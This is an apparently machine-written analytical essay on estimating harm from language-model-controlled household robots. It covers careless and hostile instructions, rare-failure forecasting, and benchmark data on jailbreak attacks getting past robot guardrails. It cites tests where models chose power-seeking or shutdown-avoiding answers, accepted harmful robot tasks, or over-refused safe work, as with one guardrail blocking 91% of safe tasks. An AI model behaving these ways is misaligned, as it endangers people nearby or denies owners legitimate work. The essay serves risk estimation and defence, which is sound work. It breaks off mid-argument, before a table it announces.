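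The 1% limit is an upper bound, so using it as the expected rate in the weighted sum would probably overstate the harm, while using zero would understate it. Someone who considers all harm rates equally likely before testing would expect a rate of 1/(n + 2) after n harmless tests. For 300 tests, that is 0.33%, or 24 events a year. That starting assumption is debatable, since few people would think a 90% harm rate as plausible as a 0.1% one.

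If one of the tests causes harm, the limit rises from about 3/n to about 4.7/n. A developer who fixes the fault cannot then report a clean record from the earlier tests, because the repaired robot is a different machine and its test count starts again from zero. The count also restarts after a software update that changes the model.

The bound also fails if the tests are not independent. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) describes running 90 prompts through each model for a total of 9,000 answers, or 100 per prompt. The repeats show how often a model fails on those 90 prompts, which single runs would miss, but they do not amount to 9,000 different prompts. For robots, the independent unit may be the home. If a robot does 100 chores in each of 30 homes without harm, an estimator can't treat the 3,000 chores as independent when the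 main dangers are features of the home, such as a staircase or a dog. If the home is the unit, n is 30, and up to 10% of homes could contain something that leads to an accident.

Finally, testers have to notice the harm. If they miss half of the harmful events, the limit doubles to 6/n.

### When the tests do not resemble homes

More tests reduce the bound only for the kind of situation that the tests cover. Suppose 2% of instructions in real homes come while a toddler is within reach of the robot, and no test includes a toddler. The tests put no limit on the harm rate in that 2%. If u is the untested share of use, the ceiling for all use is:

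u × 100% + (1 − u) × 3/n

With u at 2%, the ceiling stays just above 2% even after 300,000 harmless tests, which allows 146 harmful events a year. Another 300 harmless tests with a child-sized dummy in reach would cut the contribution of this 2% to 0.02%. Test designers should therefore first list the situations that occur in homes, test the dangerous ones more than their share of use would suggest, and then weight the results by each situation's actual share of use.

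Current benchmarks are incomplete. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator does not model the activities of people in the house. Farag and colleagues note that their scenes mainly reflect European and North American homes, and that their benchmark does not certify a robot as ready for deployment. The resulting risk estimates can be too high or too low. Planted hazards make a robot look more dangerous than it would be in a tidy flat, while leaving out people or blurred camera images makes it look safer.

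### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

Few developers can run 300,000 physical tests, so a method that predicts rare failures from a small number of tests would be valuable. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) proposes one for language models. The method is meant to predict a model's worst behavior across, say, 100,000 future queries, using perhaps 1,000 test queries that produced no failures.

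The method starts by running each test query many times. A single run shows only whether the model failed on that occasion. Many runs give the query's elicitation probability, which is the fraction of answers that show the unwanted behaviour. Two queries that both passed once may have elicitation probabilities of 1 in 50 and 1 in a billion. (When the unwanted behaviour is one specific sentence, the model's own word probabilities give the figure without repeated runs.)

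The extreme quantile Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches, so it approximates the highest probability to expect among n queries. A test set of 1,000 queries is enough to estimate Q(100) and, roughly, Q(1,000), but it contains no direct information on Q(100,000).

To extend the series, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with floods and other record events, shows that under fairly general conditions the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three shapes. The method assumes the shape known as Gumbel. In a Gumbel tail, the logarithm of S(ψ), the share of queries with a score above ψ, falls along a straight line:

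log S(ψ) = aψ + b, with a negative

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set. Setting the share to 1/n gives the forecast score, ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a, and reversing the conversion gives Q(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n))).

The straight line implies that when the worst probability is written as a power of ten, each tenfold increase in queries multiplies the exponent by the same fraction. For example, if the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴·⁵, the exponent is multiplied by three quarters. The forecast is then about 10⁻³·⁴ (1 in 2,400) for 10,000 queries and about 10⁻²·⁵ (1 in 340) for 100,000.

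The last step is the aggregate risk, which is the probability of at least one failure when each of n queries runs once:

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Jones and colleagues simulate the n probabilities, drawing ordinary ones from the test set and extreme ones from the fitted line. The aggregate risk can be high even when each query is very unlikely to cause a failure. If 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

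Forecasts from the Gumbel method were tested on machine-written queries asking for instructions on 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. Across all settings, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 86% for predictions from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of 50), so a minority of forecasts must have missed by far more than tenfold. A simpler method, which fits a log-normal curve to all the test queries, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude (a factor of 250). The Gumbel method underestimated the worst query 34% of the time, and the simpler method did so 72% of the time. For aggregate risk predicted from 1,000 queries, the Gumbel method's average error was a factor of 20.

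A second experiment is closer to cooperative use. Jones and colleagues wrote 100,000 sets of background instructions that assigned the model ordinary roles in fields such as sales and medicine, then measured how often it chose multiple-choice answers such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown. The forecast of the worst-case probability was off by 5 percentage points on average.

These estimates assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. The paper leaves changes between testing and deployment to future work and acknowledges that attackers may adapt their queries to the model.

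Later work builds on the method. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates the elicitation probabilities with less compute by steering the model towards harmful answers, so that they appear more often, and then correcting the count for the steering. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) keeps the Gumbel-tail forecast unchanged but fine-tunes the model, aiming to make the tail of its risk scores easier to forecast.

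### Whether the forecast carries over to robots

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* also claims the first application of the method outside language-model behaviour, so there is little experience with such uses. The method could plausibly work for a robot's planner. A developer could place the planner in 1,000 simulated kitchens, run the same instruction 100 times in each, record how often the plan is unsafe, and extrapolate from the ten worst kitchens. That requires 100,000 simulated runs, which is feasible. The same runs on a physical robot would take about ten weeks of continuous operation at a minute each.

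Injuries are too rare for this procedure. If the chance of injury in a given kitchen is 1 in 100,000, 100 runs will almost always show none, and the method has no score to fit. Jones and colleagues had a milder form of this problem and raised the number of runs from 100 to 500 for some substances. A robot developer would need to count a more frequent warning sign, such as a knife left within a child's reach, and separately estimate how often it leads to injury.

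The shape of the tail is a bigger worry. A language model's chance of producing a bad answer can vary smoothly from one wording to the next, which makes it possible to extrapolate from the fitted line. But some physical dangers have a threshold. A child standing where the cameras cannot see may turn a harmless movement into an almost certain collision, and if no kitchen in the test set has such a blind spot, that danger cannot be predicted from the ten worst kitchens.

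Homes may also differ from the test kitchens in ways that change over time. People who volunteer for a trial probably watch the robot more closely than later buyers do, and owners who come to trust it may ask for riskier chores. The forecast therefore seems more useful for ranking two versions of a planner, or for deciding which simulated kitchens to test more, than for estimating the harm rate in the weighted sum.

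### How often people give careless instructions

Careless use needs its own estimates of harm rate and share of instructions. Testers can partly measure the harm rate by presenting a robot with dangerous situations and seeing what it does. Cui and colleagues report that in single-image tasks where the right response was to refuse, ask or add safeguards, Opus 5.5 simply proceeded 4.6% of the time. If 1% of instructions are dangerous in context, which is the guess in Failure-First's model, a robot with that error rate and 20 instructions a day would proceed without any precaution about 3.4 times a year. If the share is 0.1%, it would do so about once in three years. These events may not injure anyone. However, the rate of unsafe responses may be higher than 4.6%, because that figure excludes cases where the model added the wrong safeguard.

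The missing number is the share of instructions that are dangerous in context. Three kinds of record could help to supply it.

Consumer-injury data show which household activities hurt people. The main US source is the National Electronic Injury Surveillance System (NEISS), in which the Consumer Product Safety Commission collects reports from a sample of hospital emergency departments. *EMBGUARD* (Choi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) uses NEISS and the World Health Organization's classification of diseases and injuries to define seven types of risk for robots, including fire, cuts, falls and toxic exposure. It uses the records to choose the types of risk, not to estimate how often each occurs. Its training set has 7,800 risky examples and 7,300 benign ones, a balance that suits training but does not reflect the mix of risky and benign situations in a home.

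Injury records can show how many people went to hospital with kettle burns, but not how often people carried a kettle safely, so an analyst would have to estimate use from household surveys. The records also omit near misses and injuries treated at home. Most importantly, they cover people who did the task themselves. Someone calling to a robot from the next room can't see a toddler on the floor, as they could if they were carrying the kettle. Robots may therefore receive careless instructions that have no equivalent in the injury data.

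Workplace-accident data often include the denominator for an accident rate, because employers record hours worked. The data suit warehouse robots better than home robots, since they cover trained adults in supervised places and leave out small children. Accident reports also tend to focus on the injury and the equipment, so they may omit the instruction that preceded the accident. Employers have reasons to under-report minor events, and dangerous orders that happen to cause no harm usually go unrecorded.

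Of these sources, only robot logs let a developer count instructions directly. The developer could draw 1,000 instructions at random, show reviewers the camera images from the moment each was given, and ask whether carrying it out literally would have been dangerous. If the reviewers find no dangerous instructions, the zero-failure bound again means the share could still be as high as 0.3%, or about 22 careless instructions a year. Careless instructions probably cluster around busy times such as mealtimes, so the developer should sample those hours more heavily and correct for the oversampling afterwards.

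Logs have their own gaps. Reviewers cannot judge a danger that the cameras did not capture, and the robot's own judgement is worst in those blind spots. An injury may also happen after the log seems to end well, as when a child finds a knife an hour after the robot put it on the table. Early owners are unlikely to represent later ones. Some families may refuse to share video from their homes, and they may well differ from the rest in how many children they have or how carefully they behave. A developer who relies on the remaining logs therefore needs to ask those families at least a few basic questions about who lives with them.

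## Estimating harm from hostile use

Accidents depend mainly on how many instructions a robot receives. Attacks depend on how many people want to misuse it and how determined they are, so it is easier to write the hostile term of the weighted sum in terms of people:

harm from hostile use = hostile people × tries per person × hazard success rate × severity

The estimate can use the number of hostile people times the attempts each one makes, instead of exposure times the hostile share, without changing the total. Field studies and vandalism reports give some idea of how many people are hostile and how persistent they are, and attack tests measure how often an attempt succeeds. There are hardly any data on how severe the harm is.

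### How many people are hostile

Most observations of hostile use come from public places, and few include a usable count of the people who met the robot. In a field experiment from *Too good to be true* (2024), a small humanoid robot offered free gifts to people who did not know they were in a study. Several of them stole from the robot or handled it aggressively, while 388 ignored it. If "several" means five, they made up at most 1.3% of the people the robot met, because that figure leaves out everyone who stopped and behaved politely.

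Rates of verbal abuse are much higher. *Verbal Disinhibition towards Robots is Associated with General Antisociality* (2018) cites earlier studies in which abuse made up between 10% and more than 40% of what people said to artificial agents. But insulting a robot is different from ordering it to hurt someone. Using 10% as the hostile share would mean assuming two attacks a day in every home that gives its robot 20 instructions a day.

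Driverless taxis have the longest record of operating among strangers. They do not take orders from a language model, but people can interfere with them as with any robot in the street. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) draws on reports of 78 crashes over seven months. In each, a Waymo robotaxi was driving itself, and someone was injured or an airbag opened. One driver appears to have hit the Waymo on purpose. The cars probably drove more than 100 million miles in that period, so the observed rate is at most about one serious deliberate crash per 100 million miles. Because this estimate rests on a single event, the true rate could be nearly five times as high.

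Those reports leave out attacks that caused no injury or airbag deployment, which are probably most attacks. Stumpf's *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* reports that police link one man to about 30 egg-throwing incidents since Waymo started service there in September. Waymo let its investigators report only seven of them, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *A man in Denver has trapped and egged Waymo cars 30 times*, so police files would show less than a quarter. The district attorney's office saw no damage and brought no charges, so court records would show none. Waymo has just over 100 cars in the city, so 30 attacks in about three months come to roughly 1.2 per car per year, all linked to one man.

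Press reports of attacks on delivery robots are even harder to turn into a rate. The Business Times' *This robot will deliver your food, if it doesn’t get smashed first* (2026) describes about five attacks in the past year and quotes an analyst who says roughly 5,000 robots deliver in the US, "mostly without incident". That works out to one attack per 1,000 robots a year, but the five are only the attacks the newspaper chose to describe. The article also describes a man in Los Angeles who set a toppled robot upright, found the same robot being beaten three hours later, and said he had rescued others before.

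Vandalism also doesn't fit the definition of hostile use well, since someone who throws eggs at a robotaxi may not want the car to hurt anyone or break its rules. *robot vandalism a senseless act* (2026) argues that some attacks on robots are political or ideological, not malicious. Someone who objects to delivery robots on the pavement has no obvious reason to injure a neighbour with a household robot, so vandalism rates shouldn't go directly into the hostile-use term for a home robot.

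An attack on a robot can also harm bystanders. SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked* (2026) reports that a man punched the windows of a Waymo for six minutes while three passengers sat inside, unable to leave safely. The attacker gave the car no instruction, so physical interference needs an arrival rate separate from that of hostile instructions.

In homes, the attacker is more likely to be someone the resident knows. King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* (2025) mentions FBI reports on technology-based abuse, including stalking with tracking tags and spy cameras. These reports show that some people use consumer technology to abuse others, but not in what fraction of households this happens.

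Companies that run chatbots have a different kind of evidence, because they can examine requests and block abusive accounts. Estimating the hostile share of use from the number of blocked accounts also requires the total number of accounts, the number of hostile requests per blocked account, and the fraction of abusers the company misses. For example, if a company blocks 10,000 of its 100 million accounts (0.01%) but catches only one abuser in five, 0.05% of accounts are abusive.

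Chatbot conversations allow a rough check on how common hostile use is. Yu and colleagues' published refusal and failure rates for Claude 3 Haiku imply that about 0.14% of the conversations they used were hate and toxicity requests and about 0.05% were self-harm requests. Neither category measures hostile intent, since many people who ask about self-harm need help. Chatbot users also type in private, whereas someone giving a robot a violent order aloud may have to do so in front of their family.

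### How often one person tries

Hostile acts are concentrated among a few people. OECD's *Waymo Slasher Charged with 17 Counts of Robotaxi Vandalism* (2024) reports that prosecutors in San Francisco charged one man over attacks on robotaxis within three days. Groups can also attack repeatedly. IEEE Spectrum's *Children Beating Up Robot Inspires New Escape Maneuver System* describes unsupervised children in an Osaka shopping complex who repeatedly punched, kicked and shook a robot that researchers were operating remotely.

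Figures such as 17 attacks in three days or 30 in three months are not typical, since cases reach the news partly because the person kept going. But they show that an average can depend on one or two people. If one resident of a district attacks robots 30 times and the other 999 never do, a survey of 100 residents has a 90% chance of missing that person and finding no attacks.

The fraction of people who are hostile can be much larger than the hostile share of instructions. Suppose one home in 500 contains a hostile person who can instruct the robot, and this person tries to misuse it ten times a year. In a fleet of 10,000 robots, one per home, 20 such people make 200 hostile attempts a year. If each robot also receives 20 ordinary instructions a day, the fleet receives 73 million a year, so the hostile share is about 3 in a million. An estimator who used 1 in 500 as the hostile share would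 predict 146,000 hostile attempts a year, 730 times too many.

A trial that finds no hostile users is weak evidence that they are rare. If a manufacturer follows 1,000 homes for a year and finds none, up to 0.3% of homes could still have one under the zero-failure bound. In a fleet of 10,000, that is 30 people, and if each tried to cause harm 30 times a year, the fleet would face 900 attempts a year. The true number could be higher, because people who live with someone abusive may be less likely to volunteer for a trial or to report what happens during one.

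### Correcting the hostile share for detector errors

A manufacturer with access to instruction logs could count hostile instructions directly, probably with an automatic detector, since nobody can read millions of instructions. The count would depend on the detector's sensitivity, which is the fraction of hostile instructions it flags, and its specificity, which is the fraction of other instructions it does not flag.

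The flagged rate, which is the fraction of all instructions that the detector flags, is the sum of correct flags and false alarms:

flagged rate = share × sensitivity + (1 − share) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the share gives the correction:

true share = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a detector with 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity flags 1.2% of instructions. The true share of hostile instructions is then (0.012 + 0.99 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.002 ÷ 0.79, or about 0.25%. Out of 100,000 instructions, about 253 are hostile, and the detector flags 203 of them. It also flags 997 of the 99,747 ordinary instructions, so about five out of six flags are false alarms.

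The answer depends heavily on the specificity:

| Specificity | Estimated hostile share |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.50% |
| 99.5% | 0.88% |
| 99% | 0.25% |
| 98.8% | 0% |
| 98.5% | −0.38% |

At a specificity of 98.8%, false alarms alone would account for every flag. A negative estimate means the assumed specificity is wrong for these logs, perhaps because the developer measured it on instructions unlike the ones people give. Sensitivity matters less. With specificity at 99%, lowering sensitivity from 80% to 60% raises the estimate only from 0.25% to 0.34%.

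The developer therefore has to know the specificity precisely. If reviewers check 10,000 ordinary instructions and the detector flagged 100 of them, the specificity is 99%, give or take 0.2 percentage points, and the hostile share could be between zero and 0.5%. Checking 100,000 ordinary instructions narrows that range to between 0.17% and 0.33%.

Sensitivity is difficult to measure for a different reason. In the example, the detector leaves 98,800 instructions unflagged, and only 51 of them are hostile, so a reviewer would have to read nearly 2,000 on average to find one. Developers can instead measure sensitivity on attacks they write themselves, but these probably omit attacks by people who hide their intentions well. The measured sensitivity is therefore likely to be too high and the estimated share too low.

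### How often a try ends in physical harm

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the hazard success rate in simulated homes in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*. A guardrail is a separate program that inspects a robot's instructions, plans or movements and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. The benchmark reuses 300 hazardous and 300 safe tasks from Yin and colleagues. The hazardous tasks cover ten kinds of risk, including fire, electric shock and poisoning, and the researchers applied five published attack methods to each one. They tested six guardrails in twelve configurations, along with a robot that had no guardrail.

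The bypass rate is the fraction of hazardous attempts in which the guardrail never intervened. These are results with GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, as the planner:

| Guardrail | Bypass rate | Hazard success rate | Safe tasks wrongly blocked | Safe tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.7% | – | 64.8% |
| AgentSpec | 80.5% | 35.6% | 3.4% | 63.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision, reading the plan | 44.4% | 21.2% | 21.7% | 53.0% |
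| EMBGuard, reading the plan | 38.0% | 19.6% | 31.1% | 45.8% |
| RoboSafe | 7.2% | 5.8% | 91.0% | 11.3% |

Without a guardrail, about 48% of attempts ended in the harmful outcome. Several guardrails reduced this to about 20%. One of them, Llama Guard reading only the instruction, wrongly blocked just 2.7% of safe tasks and came first in the benchmark's combined ranking. Choi and colleagues trained the guardrail EMBGuard with the help of injury records.

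The bypass rate is much higher than the hazard success rate for most guardrails. When Llama Guard screened the instruction, it let 40.0% of attempts through, but only 20.1% of all attempts ended in harm. About half of the attempts that got through caused no harm, roughly the same proportion as with no guardrail. Llama Guard therefore seems to have stopped attempts that would have failed anyway about as often as attempts that would have succeeded. Using the bypass rate as the harm rate would double the hostile term.

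The bypass rate can also underestimate the rate of harm. Against one attack method, RoboSafe missed 4.0% of attempts, but 4.4% ended in harm, so at least one attempt caused harm even though the guardrail had intervened. RoboSafe checks each movement just before it happens, so the robot may already have carried out part of the plan by the time RoboSafe intervenes.

RoboSafe had the lowest hazard success rate but blocked 91% of safe tasks, which made it almost unusable. In a home with 20 instructions a day, that would be 18 refusals a day, compared with about one every two days for Llama Guard applied to the instruction. The number of tasks wrongly blocked for each harm prevented depends on the hostile share. At a share of 0.25%, Llama Guard would prevent about 69 harmful outcomes per 100,000 instructions and wrongly block 2,700 tasks, or 39 for each harm prevented. RoboSafe would prevent 105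 and wrongly block about 91,000, or 865 for each harm prevented. Many owners would probably switch such a guardrail off, leaving them with the hazard success rate of an unguarded robot.

These guardrails would also be poor at estimating the hostile share. When Llama Guard reads the instruction, it has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 97.3% on this benchmark. It would flag 2.7% of instructions if nobody ever attacked the robot, and 3.3% if 1% of instructions were hostile. The benchmark has only 300 safe tasks, so the uncertainty in the specificity is larger than the difference between those two figures.

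When Llama Guard and EMBGuard were given the robot's camera image as well as the text, they blocked fewer safe tasks but let more attacks through. With Llama Guard reading the plan, the hazard success rate rose from 21% to 34%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the image, which mostly shows ordinary household objects, dilutes the warning signs in the text. This is a problem in homes, where many dangers are visible only in the scene.

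The hazard success rate also depends on the planner. When the planner was DeepSeek-V3.2, an open model, the rate without a guardrail was 41.9%, slightly lower than with GPT-4o. With the RoboSafe guardrail, however, it was 15.1%, nearly three times as high as with GPT-4o. With another guardrail, MADRA, it was 24.6%, compared with 13.4% for GPT-4o. A developer therefore can't apply a guardrail's published rate to a robot that uses a different model.

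The 48% figure is an average over five attack methods, whose individual rates ranged from 32% to 55%. It would be the right number only if attackers picked a method at random, but real attackers can choose their method. With 300 tasks, the sampling error is about ±6 percentage points, which is small compared with the differences between methods.

Estimating injuries from these rates also requires the probability that an attack that succeeds in simulation would hurt someone in reality. For some tasks, a program checked whether the simulated objects ended up in the state the attacker wanted, and for the rest, GPT-4o judged the robot's actions. Neither method measures whether anyone would have been hurt. A simulated robot may leave a room in a state that could start a fire, but in a real home someone might notice and fix it. A real robot might also drop the object on the way. Both possibilities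 would make the injury rate lower than the hazard success rate, although newer attack methods could raise it.

### Harmful requests in plain words

Many hostile users will not know any attack method and will simply ask the robot to do something harmful. Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, asked four chatbots available in December 2023 to imagine controlling a robot and rate 31 harmful tasks as acceptable or unacceptable.

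| Chatbot | Harmful tasks rated acceptable (of 31) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| HuggingChat, running Llama 2 | 10 | 32% |
| ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5 | 8 | 26% |
| Gemini | 3 | 10% |
| Copilot, running GPT-4 | 1 | 3% |

All four chatbots accepted only one of the harmful tasks, taking away a person's mobility aid without permission. By the study's standard, one such approval makes a model unsafe for controlling a robot. That standard suits a decision about release, but it does not estimate how often a model would accept harmful tasks. Each chatbot rated each task once, and with one failure in 31 tasks, the true failure rate could be as high as 15%.

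The chatbots also rated tasks without carrying them out. The prompt asked them whether each task was acceptable, while a robot's owner will usually just give the order. When Azeem and colleagues asked only how difficult each task was, mistakes, including wrongly rejected ordinary tasks, rose from about an eighth of all ratings to about a fifth. A robot that isn't asked whether a task is acceptable may therefore do worse than the table suggests.

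In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) gave 270 harmful instructions to 72 language models, each controlling a simulated robot in a room with three patients, a nurse and a visitor. The instructions covered nine kinds of misconduct, such as stealing supplies, breaching privacy and delaying an emergency response. The models' responses violated medical ethics in 54.4% of cases on average, and the rates for individual models ranged from 6.3% to 98.1%.

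An estimator should use the violation rate of the model the robot runs, not the 54.4% average across 72 models. The median rate was 23.7% for proprietary models and 72.8% for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Newer models had lower rates in both groups. Hospitals may still end up using open-weight models, because privacy rules can make it difficult to send patient data to an outside company. For 17 of the worst models, adding a reminder to behave responsibly lowered the average violation rate only from 90.1% to 84.6%.

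The models did not achieve low violation rates by refusing everything. On average, they refused 11.9% of 270 harmless versions of the same instructions, and across all 72 models, refusing harmless requests was not significantly linked to refusing harmful ones. Within both the Claude and Gemini families, though, safer models tended to refuse more harmless instructions.

The violation rate also differs from a hazard success rate because GPT-5.4 judged the answers and planned actions, and the simulation assumed that the robot carried out each action correctly. Some violations, such as showing a patient's records on a television, injure nobody. About 56% of the instructions threatened patient welfare, so an estimate of injuries should use only the results for those instructions.

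The most recent models probably refuse nearly all plain harmful requests, judging by the results of Cui and colleagues. If a robot uses one of these models, most of the estimated harm from hostile use would come from people who know an attack method. If it uses an older or open model, an angry person with no technical knowledge could get it to cause harm.

An estimator can combine the harm from plain harmful requests with the harm from attack methods. If a model accepts 24% of plain harmful requests and the robot completes 65% of those it accepts, which is the completion rate for safe tasks in the table of guardrails, about 15% of plain requests end in harm. If nine out of ten hostile attempts are plain requests and the tenth uses an attack method that works 48% of the time, the overall hazard success rate is 0.9 × 15% + 0.1 × 48%, or about 18%. The nine-to-one split is a guess, and nobody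 seems to have measured it.

### Several tries at the same robot

A hostile person who fails once can try again. If each try succeeds with probability q and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ. If q is 20%, the chance of at least one success in five tries is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

| Chance per try | Five tries | Thirty tries |
|---|---|---|
| 48% | 96% | more than 99.9% |
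| 20% | 67% | 99.9% |
| 5.8% | 26% | 83% |

A guardrail that lowers the hazard success rate from 48% to 5.8% makes a single try about eight times less likely to succeed. But if someone tries 30 times, the guardrail only reduces the chance of harm from near certainty to 83%.

Repeated tries at a hostile request are not independent. A robot that refuses a request once will often refuse it again, because the same model is processing nearly the same words. Suppose that half of all hostile requests never work on a given robot and the other half work 40% of the time. The average is still 20% per try, but at least one of five tries at the same request succeeds only 46% of the time. In the extreme case, where 20% of requests always work and the rest never do, five tries succeed no more often than one.

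An attacker can learn from each refusal and change the request, so later attempts may be more likely to succeed. Failures can also reduce the chance of harm, if the attacker loses interest or the owner notices and removes the attacker's access. Published rates per attempt don't settle which effect is larger, because testers define an attempt differently. For example, one of the five methods that Wang and colleagues used runs for up to ten rounds against the planner, and the benchmark counts the outcome as one attempt.

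The weighted sum needs the expected number of harmful events, not the chance of at least one success. Five tries with a 20% chance of success each produce one event on average, whether or not the tries are independent, as long as the person makes all five. If the tries are independent, someone who makes up to five but stops after the first success makes 3.4 tries and causes 0.67 events on average. An estimate of tries per person that comes from logs already accounts for people who stopped early, so multiplying it by 20% is correct. Multiplying it by 67%, the chance of at least one success in five tries, would count the repetition twice.

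### How severe intended harm is

Intended harm is likely to be more severe on average than accidental harm, though no data on robots are available to estimate the difference. Someone who wants to injure a person can choose the moment, the victim and the object, and can give the robot another order if the first does little damage. A robot that spills hot water by mistake may spill it on the floor, while someone using the robot as a weapon will wait until the victim is within reach. People nearby usually try to help after an accident, but an attacker may act when the victim is alone.

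Much of the recorded hostility has been mild. Attack of the Fanboy reports that the egg-throwing in Denver cost about $2,000, or less than $70 per attack. The average severity of hostile use depends on the share of attackers who want to hurt someone rather than annoy a company or amuse their friends.

The average severity of hostile acts depends heavily on how many cause critical injuries. Suppose that out of 100 successful hostile acts, 90 injure nobody, nine cause minor injuries and one causes a critical injury. The average severity is (9 × 0.003 + 0.593) ÷ 100, or about 0.006 of a death. That is one and a half times the 0.004 for accidents in the earlier example with one death in a thousand. If ten of the acts cause critical injuries instead of one, the average rises to about 0.06, fifteen times the figure for accidents. An estimator can narrow this range by considering who can reach the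 robot. A pavement robot mostly meets strangers, while a home robot's attacker probably knows the victim and may have a personal motive.

A robot's body limits how much harm an attacker can do with it. A slow robot that can lift only two kilograms cannot do what an industrial arm can, but it can still carry a knife or turn on a gas hob. An estimator should list the robot's strength and speed, and also what it can reach in a typical home.

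Success and severity are also linked, so multiplying their averages can give the wrong answer. In tests by Nakao and Takemoto, models refused openly destructive instructions more often than ones that resembled ordinary work, such as changing the settings on a medical device. Suppose half of all hostile attempts are openly violent, succeed 10% of the time and have a severity of 0.5, and the other half look routine, succeed 40% of the time and have a severity of 0.05. The expected harm per attempt is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.05, or 0.035. Multiplying the average success rate of 25% by the average severity of 0.275 gives 0.069, almost twice as much. This method would instead underestimate harm if the most harmful requests were the easiest to get past the safeguards, as could happen with medical devices that keep a patient alive. To avoid both errors, the estimator can multiply the number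 of attempts, success rate and severity for each kind of harm and then add the results.

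## Combining the terms in a worked estimate with its uncertainty

Once an estimator has a share, a harm rate and a severity for each group of users, the weighted sum takes only a few lines of arithmetic. All inputs in this example are illustrative. It assumes a fleet of 1,000 household robots that each receive 20 instructions a day, or 7.3 million a year in total.

### A thousand household robots

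About 99% of the instructions are cooperative and cause 5 harmful events per million. Another 1% are careless and cause 500 per million. One instruction in 10,000 is hostile, and 20% of hostile instructions end in harm.

| Group | Instructions a year | Harm rate | Harmful events a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative use | about 7.23 million | 5 per million | 36 |
| Careless use | 73,000 | 500 per million | 36.5 |
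| Hostile use | 730 | 20% | 146 |
| All use | 7.3 million | 30 per million | 219 |

The fleet causes about 219 harmful events a year, or one per home every four and a half years. If the estimator left out hostile use, the total would be 73. Hostile instructions make up 0.01% of use but cause two thirds of the harmful events.

Some of these inputs have more support than others. The 20% is close to the hazard success rate that several guardrails allowed in simulated homes. The cooperative rate lies between the two earlier guesses from planning benchmarks, 1.3 and about 650 per million. Nobody has measured the hostile share in homes, so 1 in 10,000 is little more than a placeholder.

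The same hostile share can also describe very different situations. If 730 people each make one hostile attempt, 146 harmful events are plausible. Two people who each try every day for a year also make 730 attempts, so the calculation gives 73 harmful events per person, but in practice someone would unplug the robot or call the police long before that.

Severity weights increase the contribution of hostile use. In the earlier examples, the average accident counted as 0.004 of a death, and the average hostile event as about 0.006 or 0.06, depending on whether 1% or 10% of hostile events caused a critical injury.

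| Measure | Ordinary use | Hostile use | Hostile part of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful events | 73 | 146 | 67% |
| Death-equivalents, if 1 hostile event in 100 is critical | 0.29 | 0.9 | 76% |
| Death-equivalents, if 10 hostile events in 100 are critical | 0.29 | 8.7 | 97% |

At $14.2 million per death, the total is about $17 million a year in the milder case and $128 million in the more severe one, or $17,000 and $128,000 per robot, for a machine that might sell for $20,000. Ordinary use alone would cost about $4,100 per robot a year. A manufacturer who got these results would have to find out whether the inputs were too pessimistic or the product was unfit for sale.

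### The break-even share

Hostile use and ordinary use cause the same number of harmful events when

share × hostile harm rate = (1 − share) × ordinary harm rate

Solving for the share gives

break-even share = ordinary harm rate ÷ (ordinary harm rate + hostile harm rate)

The ordinary harm rate is usually much smaller than the hazard success rate, so the break-even share is roughly the first divided by the second. In the fleet, ordinary use causes 73 events in 7.3 million instructions, or 10 per million. Dividing by the 20% hazard success rate gives a break-even share of 50 per million, or 1 in 20,000. That is 365 hostile attempts a year, or one a day across the 1,000 homes. The assumed share of 1 in 10,000 is twice the break-even share, so hostile use causes twice as many events as ordinary use.

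To include severity, the estimator multiplies each harm rate by the average severity of its events. The break-even share then falls to about 1 in 31,000 in the milder case and 1 in 300,000 in the more severe one.

Making the robot safer in ordinary use also lowers the break-even share. If a software update halves the ordinary harm rate but doesn't change the defences against attacks, the break-even share falls to 1 in 40,000. Total harm goes down, but attackers cause a larger share of it.

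The same formula explains why Failure-First concluded that ordinary use dominates. Failure-First assumes 0.06 ordinary harms in 60 instructions an hour, or 1 harm per 1,000 instructions, and that 10% of attacks succeed. The break-even share of attacks is therefore about 1%. But it also assumes one attack per 6,000 instructions, a sixtieth of that share, so ordinary use must cause sixty times as much harm as attacks in its model.

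### When the hostile share is a range

An estimator who doesn't know the hostile share can give a range instead of a single number. Suppose it could be anywhere from 1 in a million to 1 in 100, with an equal chance for each tenfold step. Statisticians call this a log-uniform distribution. Its median is 1 in 10,000, the share in the fleet example, but its mean is much higher:

mean = (highest − lowest) ÷ ln(highest ÷ lowest) = 0.009999 ÷ 9.21 ≈ 0.00109

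That is about 1 in 920, or 11 times the median. Multiplying it by 7.3 million instructions and a 20% success rate gives an expected 1,585 hostile events a year, whereas using the median would give 146. The table shows where these events come from.

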